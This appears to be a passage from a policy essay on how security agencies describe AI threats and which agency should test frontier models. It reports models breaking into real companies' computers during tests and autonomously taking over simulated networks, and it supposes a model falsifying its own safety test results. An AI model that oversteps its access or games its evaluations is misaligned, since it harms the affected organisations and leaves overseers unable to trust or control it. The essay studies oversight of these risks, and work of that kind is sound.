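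The American result is much less reliable than it looks. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". If the window moves one word at a time, as seems likely from the counts, a single use of a word appears in 15 successive windows, so the score of 0.38 seems to depend on one phrase. The published scores imply only about 2,000 windows for all the American texts, compared with more than 7,000 for the European ones. The European finding is more reliable because "health" and "safety" appear together in 715 windows.

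This study's design can reveal little about rivalry between agencies. It treats each government as one speaker, so it cannot show whether the NSA and the Commerce Department mean different things by "safety". Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts describe an ideal that officials may not follow. But the EU has certified products for decades, so their European result does fit Bigo and Abbott's shared idea that institutions describe a new problem in terms of what they already know how to do.

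### Ten people in and around Dutch intelligence

Official texts usually go through several rounds of editing, so interviews might reveal more about what staff believe. For *Friend and foe*, Veraart and Eski (2026) interviewed ten professionals in and around Dutch intelligence and security, and analysed documents. They focused on the AIVD and on "hybrid threats", hostile acts short of war such as sabotage and disinformation.

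The professionals regarded AI as both indispensable to their work and inherently risky. It could make their analysis more precise but could also introduce bias and leave them unsure what they knew. They said they used it cautiously, with legal safeguards, human oversight and small experiments.

This is some evidence against a crude version of the claim, in which agencies see danger only in other people's AI. But the interviews were mainly about AI as a tool for intelligence work, so they don't show how the AIVD ranks threats. Ten interviewees are too few to represent a whole service, and intelligence staff talking to academics have good reason to stress their caution. A better test would be to ask the people who draft threat assessments what they cut from them.

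### Bigo on catastrophic AI

Bigo is sceptical about AI catastrophe. In *The Future Perfect of Suspicion and Prediction as a Dispositive of Security* (2024), he accepts that some disaster scenarios, such as those involving environmental destruction and nuclear weapons, are serious and well founded because they come from risk analysis and scientific consensus. He puts the idea of AI replacing the human species in a different group, alongside talk of a global civil war full of cyber threats.

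He objects that this second group distracts people from structural change and leads governments to do more of what they already do, such as buying weapons, extending surveillance and drawing up lists of suspicious people. He is less dismissive of other worries about AI, such as its power to fake reality and companies' secrecy about their algorithms.

Bigo's claim that security professionals also essentially draw up the scenarios in the second group looks wrong for AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that the language of danger to all humanity came mostly from scientists and technical organisations. The best-known example is the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. American government documents in their sample did not describe AI risk as "catastrophic" with the same urgency. Scientists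 can still be mistaken or have interests of their own.

Bigo's account of what agencies do with such a fear may be more accurate. He expects them to respond to a structural risk by hunting for dangerous individuals. One structural risk in AI is that companies compete to build systems nobody fully understands. A security agency can do little about that competition, but it can look for hackers who misuse a model, or for individual models that seem dangerous. The NSA director's label for "covered" models partly fits this pattern, though it applies to software rather than people.

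Bigo is also concerned about agencies' own use of AI. He thinks officials put too much trust in software that supposedly predicts what an individual will do. That gives them another reason to describe AI as extraordinarily powerful, since the description justifies both warning about AI and buying it.

### Did the danger change, or only the description?

The main alternative to explanations based on agencies' interests is that officials became more worried because AI became more dangerous. The clearest public evidence for this is AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports tests of the model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

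One of the two kinds of test AISI used was the "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

Those challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built simulated networks, or "ranges", in which a model has to combine many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary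 office computers before reaching that equipment.

The AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the same model later finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two models that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of comparisons. The first successes on Cooling Tower make real improvement more likely.

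The ranges were easier than most real targets. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, which lacked some common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but was not sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

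AISI also has an interest in finding models dangerous, since that makes a testing body more important, and it chose the tests. But it pointed out that the tests had no defenders, which an institute trying to frighten ministers would be unlikely to do. Its results make it very hard to argue that security agencies made up the cyber threat.

Officials may concentrate on hacking partly because it is unusually easy to measure. A model either takes over the network or doesn't, but no tester can let a model help release a virus to see whether the instructions work. Clear results from hacking tests don't show that cyberattacks deserve more attention than biological weapons or loss of control. If officials do focus on hacking for this reason, they are emphasizing some threats over others without any agency wanting to.

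### Which came first?

General concern about AI and hacking came before AI models were capable hackers. In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. According to AISI, the best models that spring could barely complete beginners' tasks. The warning still wasn't premature, because the NCSC was largely thinking of simpler uses, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails, for which those models were already good enough.

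In May 2025 the NCSC thought that fully automated advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. Eleven months later, Mythos Preview took over a simulated network on its own. That network had no defenders, so the forecast may still be right, but if anything it understated the danger. One would expect the opposite from an agency determined to exaggerate the threat.

Urgent action came later, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, and Trump signed his order on testing less than two months afterwards. Because the models changed that spring while the missions of the NSA and the Treasury stayed the same, capabilities explain the timing of the alarm much better than agency interests do. They don't explain why the order dealt only with hacking.

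Before the 2024 elections, the NCSC and many politicians warned that AI would spread false information. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London then found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during the British, French and European Parliament campaigns, and no sign that any had changed a result. In October 2025 McCallum still listed manipulating elections among hostile states' uses of AI. Foreign governments do try this, but an agency that counters foreign interference has little reason to announce that one form of it has mostly failed.

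### Ministers and companies

Political leaders can change an agency's language without changing its mission or its evidence. For example, CAISI's tasks no longer included risks to civil rights after June 2025 because a new administration had different priorities, not because staff had found that those risks were harmless. The reason for AISI's renaming that year is less clear, because the British government also cited the models' growing capabilities.

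An agency's interests are hard to infer from its documents, because a minister may have set the priorities and an agency head who disagrees will seldom say so in print.

Companies influence official descriptions more directly, because governments learn about new models largely from the people who sell them. *AI in cybersecurity* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI), quotes a prediction of a "continuous AI cyber arms race" by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and makes money when customers fear attacks. UNICRI then calls this "more than a forecast; it is a stark reality" and adds that AI allows even novices to launch devastating attacks with a few prompts. That goes well beyond what AISI had shown the month before. UNICRI does seem to have exaggerated here, but by repeating a company's message rather than by pursuing its own mission.

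Anthropic faced a similar charge over Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) describes sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and they contrasted the two launches. Anthropic had described its model as dangerous enough to need an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. AISI's figures partly support the sceptics, since GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

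Perhaps officials reacted to the announcement more than to the capability. Bessent met with the banks too early to have read AISI's published results, though he may have seen private ones. A calmer response to GPT-5.5 could also be innocent, because the first model that can take over a network surprises officials, and they have already started to prepare by the time a second one does it. In any case, the sceptics' point weakens the charge that the threat was invented, because a rival company's model had much the same skills.

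### Loss of human control

Loss of control should be the best test of the claim that agencies neglect threats that don't fit their missions, because no intelligence service, police force or army was traditionally responsible for restraining software that acts against its makers' wishes. If the claim is right, agencies should have neglected this threat.

Before the summer of 2026, most security agencies largely neglected the risk of losing control of AI. AISI, a civilian body, included that risk in its work from the start. Biden's 2024 memorandum assigned classified tests for every danger except models acting autonomously, and Trump's order of June 2026 covered only hacking. Some of this neglect was reasonable, because testers may not need state secrets to see whether a model disobeys.

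MI5 is the exception. In his October 2025 speech, McCallum spoke of future risks from AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". The Independent reported that British intelligence agencies had started work on the problem and that he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore it. He also said he was not predicting a Hollywood film. The evidence at the time was thin. A House of Lords Library briefing said experts had identified theoretical ways people could lose control of AI, but nobody knew how likely or serious this was.

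McCallum's speech counts against the simple claim, since MI5 had little experience with loss of control over AI. It fits Bigo's theory better, because McCallum introduced the subject by recalling MI5's century of work against "our human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries". But he presented loss of control as a future problem, behind terrorists and hostile states, so he didn't prioritize a danger outside MI5's expertise.

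Other agencies also adapted the idea to their own work. Where MI5 saw a possible adversary, Europol suggested in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks run entirely by AI. Hegseth's Pentagon strategy of January 2026 treated imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't quite do what people intend, as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. The three passages are short, but they are the best evidence in the agencies' own words that an agency's mission shapes how it describes AI threats, because all three concern roughly the same danger and none had much data behind it.

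In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into real companies' computers during tests. Security agencies paid more attention afterwards. The joint American advice on escaped AI agents, MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre and a British promise of work on containment all came in October. Nobody has systematically counted official statements before and after the incidents, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Resignations and press coverage that autumn would also have put pressure on officials.

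The incidents were failures of control, but they were also computer intrusions, which the NSA and CISA routinely handle. The joint advice covered incident response, a standard task in cyber defence. It did not try to explain why a model would break out, which is closer to AISI's research. The new events can explain the extra attention, but the agencies' existing skills probably explain why they focused on incident response. A model that quietly falsified its own safety test results without breaking into anything would be a harder case for them, and their response would be a better test of the claim.

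## Does it matter which agency tests frontier models?

The choice of agency matters a good deal for what the public learns about a model and who can challenge the test results. It probably matters less for whether anyone finds the model's dangers, because agencies can share staff and secrets. AISI, a civilian institute, draws on GCHQ's knowledge of hacking, for example. But working with a civilian institute wouldn't easily give an intelligence agency the same freedom to publish.

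### The case for the NSA

The NSA's staff break into foreign networks and watch other states do the same, so they know what skilled hacking looks like. If a model gets into a test network by an unusual route, a civilian engineer may see only that it succeeded, while an NSA analyst may recognise a method that a Chinese group already uses or realise that no known group could have done it. The second finding calls for a much stronger warning.

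Secret flaws also make better test questions, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that only the NSA knows. A leaked test would show foreign hackers which attacks the American government can detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this point in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, although she opposes the NSA's role.

The NSA would examine new models even if another agency had the official job, because it has to understand offensive AI, if only to predict how other countries' hackers will use it. Early test results would also help it repair military and intelligence networks.

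Civilian bodies struggle to hire testers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts these bodies need could easily earn more at private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The NSA also pays government salaries, but it already employs many hackers and can offer them work that would be illegal at almost any other employer.

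These are good reasons for the NSA to take part in cyber tests, but weaker reasons for its director to have the final say, because NSA staff could write secret questions for cleared testers at CAISI to use. They also have little bearing on tests for chemical or biological dangers.

### What the critics say, and what the order allows

Hickok, who heads the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects mainly to the secrecy. She argues that under the June order, the public will not know where the NSA sets its threshold or whether it applies the threshold consistently. Developers without security clearances may not know either, nor may the security staff of companies that run power grids and hospitals.

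The text in the Federal Register is somewhat more flexible, since it lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), this leaves the choice to the NSA's director. The order reads more naturally as giving that choice to the three agencies that build the benchmark, and letting the director decide only which models are "covered". The order neither forbids nor requires an unclassified summary.

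Later events support Hickok better than the order's text does. The order did not classify the voluntary framework for developers, but the White House kept it private. A White House official said it was finished by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but even the largest developers had not seen the details before a briefing three days later. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished. A small company that missed the briefing would not have known what joining the framework involved. There is no sign that the NSA asked for this secrecy.

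Hickok also complains that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role and leaves no way to get information through freedom of information requests. She is right that the order provides none of these, but it tells agencies to follow existing law, which requires intelligence agencies to keep two congressional committees informed of their intelligence activities. Those activities may well include the benchmark. The two committees mostly hear such matters in private, and the science committees, which know CAISI best, may never see the results. Anyone can still file a freedom of information request, but the government can refuse to release classified material, and a separate law protects details of the NSA's activities. Hickok therefore overstates the legal barrier, though not by much in practice. Civilian testing would only partly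 solve the problem, because CAISI can withhold companies' trade secrets.

She contrasts the order with drug approvals and environmental permits, for which the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts can review. Formal procedure is less necessary for the NSA's label, which cannot keep a product off the market or stop a project as those decisions can. It would become more necessary if, for example, insurers began charging more to cover companies that use a labelled model. American courts usually review only agency decisions that have legal consequences, and the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that disputed the label alone would probably have no case. Anthropic could sue over its supply-chain designation because that barred it from government work.

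The criticisms in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) are as much about civilian agencies as about the NSA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, points out that the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. It thinks the Treasury lacks the expertise to fill the gap. It also mentions a political purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025. If its account is right, the NSA may be the least damaged of the three agencies that build the benchmark, which would weaken the case for taking the work away from it.

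The Brennan Center also asks who decides whether a model is safe to release if officials and the developer still disagree after 30 days. Under the order, the developer decides, although the export controls on Anthropic showed that officials could use older powers. The centre's worry about political influence is also well founded, though CAISI has been subject to such influence too.

A deeper objection concerns who decides how much danger is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a number anyone could dispute. The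 paper mainly criticises AI companies and predates the June order, but its argument applies to an NSA director who both measures hacking ability and decides in secret how much is too much. It would apply equally to a CAISI director who did the same.

### Whom to tell about a flaw

The NSA both uses AI's offensive capabilities and judges the risks. Suppose it is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds an unknown flaw in a popular router. American hospitals use the router, and so does a foreign army that the NSA wants to spy on.

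The agency could tell the router's manufacturer, which would fix the flaw for everyone, including the foreign army. It could tell the AI developer, which might then train the model to refuse such work but would also learn about the flaw. It could tell the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. Or it could tell nobody and use the flaw.

The government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process would help officials decide whether to tell the manufacturer about a software flaw, but it has no rule about telling a developer what its model can do. The June order doesn't require the NSA to use the clearinghouse either.

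The NSA would be less tempted than usual to keep quiet about the flaw, because the model's customers could find it too within weeks of the model's release. But the NSA could also recommend a later or narrower release, an option it lacks with an ordinary flaw. That might be excellent safety advice, and it would also keep the flaw useful for longer. Outsiders couldn't tell which reason was behind the recommendation. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has done this.

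Moving the test to CAISI would reduce the conflict without removing it. The review process covers flaws that any agency finds, so the NSA would probably learn about the router flaw anyway. But CAISI has no use for the flaw and would be more likely to argue for telling both companies.

The NSA also depends on companies whose products it evaluates. In April 2026, a source told Axios that parts of the Defense Department beyond the NSA were using Mythos Preview (Kanchwala, 2026, *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). Two months later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency could no longer use Mythos 5, a newer model. An agency that badly wants a product has a reason to stay on good terms with its maker, and a dispute between the maker and the agency's parent department can interfere with the agency's work.

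### Civilian testers have interests too

CAISI belongs to a department whose mission is economic growth. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, noted that CAISI's tasks since June 2025 include resisting foreign regulation of American products and securing American dominance of AI standards. Those tasks give CAISI a reason to go easy on American models and be hard on Chinese ones. But when CAISI publishes a comparison, other researchers can at least repeat some of the tests and look for bias.

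A civilian host doesn't guarantee attention to civilian harms either. In November 2023, Oduro attended the workshop that began the US institute's work with outside groups. The plan included a working group on society and technology, and she asked for every group to address problems such as discrimination. That did not happen, and the society and technology group became one on safety and security. This was under Biden, before the White House turned against work on such problems.

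Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge makes model safety look like a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy and consumer protection. He is probably right about the emphasis, but CAISI had already lost most of its work on privacy and consumer protection while Commerce still firmly controlled it.

| | Intelligence-led testing | Civilian testing | Shared testing |
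|---|---|---|---|
| Classified threat knowledge | Direct access | Only what other agencies pass on | Good if the agencies cooperate |
| Technical staff | Strong on hacking | Can cover more subjects, but hard to recruit | Can combine both kinds of expertise |
| Conflict of interest | May want to use what it finds | May want to promote the industry | Each agency can question the other's motives |
| Publication | Rare | Normal, unless political leaders stop it | Possible for the unclassified part |
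| Accountability to legislatures and courts | Mostly private hearings; courts often defer to secrecy | Public hearings and more open records | Harder to tell who is responsible |

Shared testing looks best on the first three points, but it can spread secrecy from one agency to another. British freedom of information law does not cover GCHQ, and it exempts information that other public bodies receive from GCHQ. If GCHQ gives AISI a test question, AISI can refuse to release it. In Parliament, a special committee oversees GCHQ, mostly in private, while ordinary committees can question AISI's staff in public.

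### AISI and CAISI compared

The two institutes do similar work with very different resources. AP put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at just over one-sixth. The estimates differ mainly because they count CAISI's funding differently. AP used the $10 million that Congress provides each year. Transformer counted $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, because the loan is spread over two years.

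If AISI has $80 million, its budget is 8 times CAISI's on AP's basis and 5.3 times on Transformer's. "Almost six" implies a British budget closer to $90 million, which could reflect a different exchange rate or financial year. The smaller ratio describes what CAISI could spend in 2026, but it counts a loan that will run out, so the larger ratio is the better guide to what each institute can plan on.

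Transformer also reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Its funding per employee would then be up to about twice CAISI's, which could pay for more computing and outside research. But CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work, and Transformer describes the office as having some of the best technical talent in Washington.

The clearest difference in published results is in system cards, the reports developers issue about a model's abilities and risks. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That suggests AISI was finding more, but developers choose what to include in the cards, and they may have left out findings that CAISI made in classified settings. In September 2025, OpenAI did credit CAISI with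 finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

Money doesn't fully explain the difference in influence between CAISI and AISI. A bigger budget would let CAISI find more flaws, but it wouldn't make senior officials read about them. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the export controls in June 2026, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly gave or received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer found little sign that this affected the decision to impose the controls. Neither agency can order companies to do anything, but AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the British prime minister's AI adviser that summer.

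### Would two testers catch more than one?

In a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap between agencies, which reformers usually saw as waste. He gave the example of a car with two brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third such circuit reduces this to one in a thousand.

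If the NSA and CAISI each missed a dangerous skill in 20% of models that had it, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it in only 4%. But the agencies are not fully independent. Suppose that in 10% of these models both miss the skill for the same reason, perhaps because the developer gave them a version that hides it. If each agency still misses 20% overall and their other mistakes are independent, both would miss the skill in about 11% of the models, so the second tester would still help, but much less.

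Agencies that use the same methods can make the same errors. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, gave AP the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent made the booking can miss a serious mistake along the way. A second agency using the same test would miss it too, so a second method may be more useful than a second agency.

Overlap also produces more false alarms. If two agencies each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, independently of each other, and either flag is enough to delay a release, 19% of harmless models will face a delay. Each agency may also relax because it expects the other to catch mistakes. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, made this argument in 2004 about adding guards to nuclear plants.

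Much of the extra work from duplicate tests falls on developers, who have to give each tester special access and answer similar questions several times. The testers may also run out of time, since the June order allows at most 30 days of early access. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers. Each additional agency that holds a copy gives them another target.

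Having several agencies doesn't prevent gaps either. In August 2026 the White House told developers that its testing programme would exclude models that anyone can download, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. This has a practical reason, since early access to a model matters less when the public will soon have it too. But a foreign hacker can remove the safeguards from such a model, and CAISI, which had tested several Chinese ones, had stopped publishing by then. Landau's argument works only if the agencies test the same models for the same dangers.

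### Can companies choose the easiest tester?

In a voluntary system, a developer can favour the agency that causes it the least trouble. AP noted that companies can also limit what independent evaluators see, or stop using them.

The best evidence that this kind of choice can distort results comes from pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

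Government testers don't depend on AI developers for their salaries. Developers have kept working with AISI even though it keeps finding flaws in their models. This makes sense while AISI can't block a release, because a company would rather hear about a flaw from a friendly tester than have a criminal find it first. If a bad result could delay a launch, companies would have a much stronger reason to look for an easier tester. OpenAI may support CAISI over the NSA because it expects easier tests, or because it thinks CAISI does better work.

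Companies also want predictable rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were unhappy with inconsistent reviews, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an independent agency in which companies would have a significant say. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers and is itself supervised by a federal regulator. A single agency would stop companies from choosing among government testers. But it would also give companies some influence over the only tester left, which would make the choice of supervisor very important.

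### What Congress has considered

Several bills would put CAISI in statute, so that a future president could not simply abolish it. None had become law by December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Give it a legal basis | Introduced on 26 February 2026; an earlier version cleared a committee in 2024 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 (House) | Give it a legal basis and $20 million a year; study moving it out of NIST | Cleared the House science committee in June 2026 |
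| Great American AI Act (House) | Give it a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years | Draft published in June 2026; not introduced that summer |

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Senate bill, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June. The House bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year, slightly more than AISI gets. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources blamed the withdrawal on a House rule that limits what such a bill can authorise.

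FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains that the larger bill would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. Many Democrats did not support the bill because of that provision. One section would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors, whom developers would have to hire. Developers could still ignore the auditors' advice, and if they also chose the auditors, they would have the same opportunity as the plants in Gujarat.

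These bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reported that Democrats won both chambers in November, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had said she would support $100 million. The new Congress may therefore offer more money, although Trump could veto a bill.

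A statute would make CAISI more secure, but how much would depend on its terms. Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that he supported a legal basis for the institute but wanted it to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A law that followed his preference might protect CAISI from abolition but leave it with less testing to do. A law also wouldn't necessarily protect the staff. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, which argued in 2025 for keeping the institute and increasing its funding, notes that nearly all its employees were then on probation and so were easy to dismiss. A White House memo about probationary workers could have emptied the office without abolishing it. The Computer Security Act of 1987 also shows the limits of a statute, since it put a civilian agency in charge without giving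 it enough experts to reject the NSA's advice.

Some reformers would also separate classified testing from public testing. CAISI already leads unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A law would therefore mainly need to set out how to resolve conflicts between public and classified results, and limit how much testing officials can classify. Congress could require CAISI to test for every danger it can assess without classified information, and require the NSA to explain in writing any disagreement with CAISI's results. None of the three bills is known to do this.

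Requiring unclassified summaries would be easier, and would answer Hickok's main objection. A summary could include how many models the NSA had tested, how many were "covered", whether their developers had learned the result and how often CAISI had disagreed, none of which would help a hacker. The Director of National Intelligence already has to report how many software flaws the government discloses, so the idea has a precedent. No bill with such a requirement for the NSA's benchmark had moved through Congress by December. Companies might volunteer fewer models if they expected bad publicity, but AISI publishes far more about named models and still gets access to them.

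Other bills would help outsiders check a test after something has gone wrong. In November, House Republicans proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board would investigate the causes of major incidents, choosing cases by published criteria, but could not punish anyone. If a model attacked a hospital after the NSA had decided not to label it, the board could ask what the agency had known, though the NSA might refuse to answer in public.
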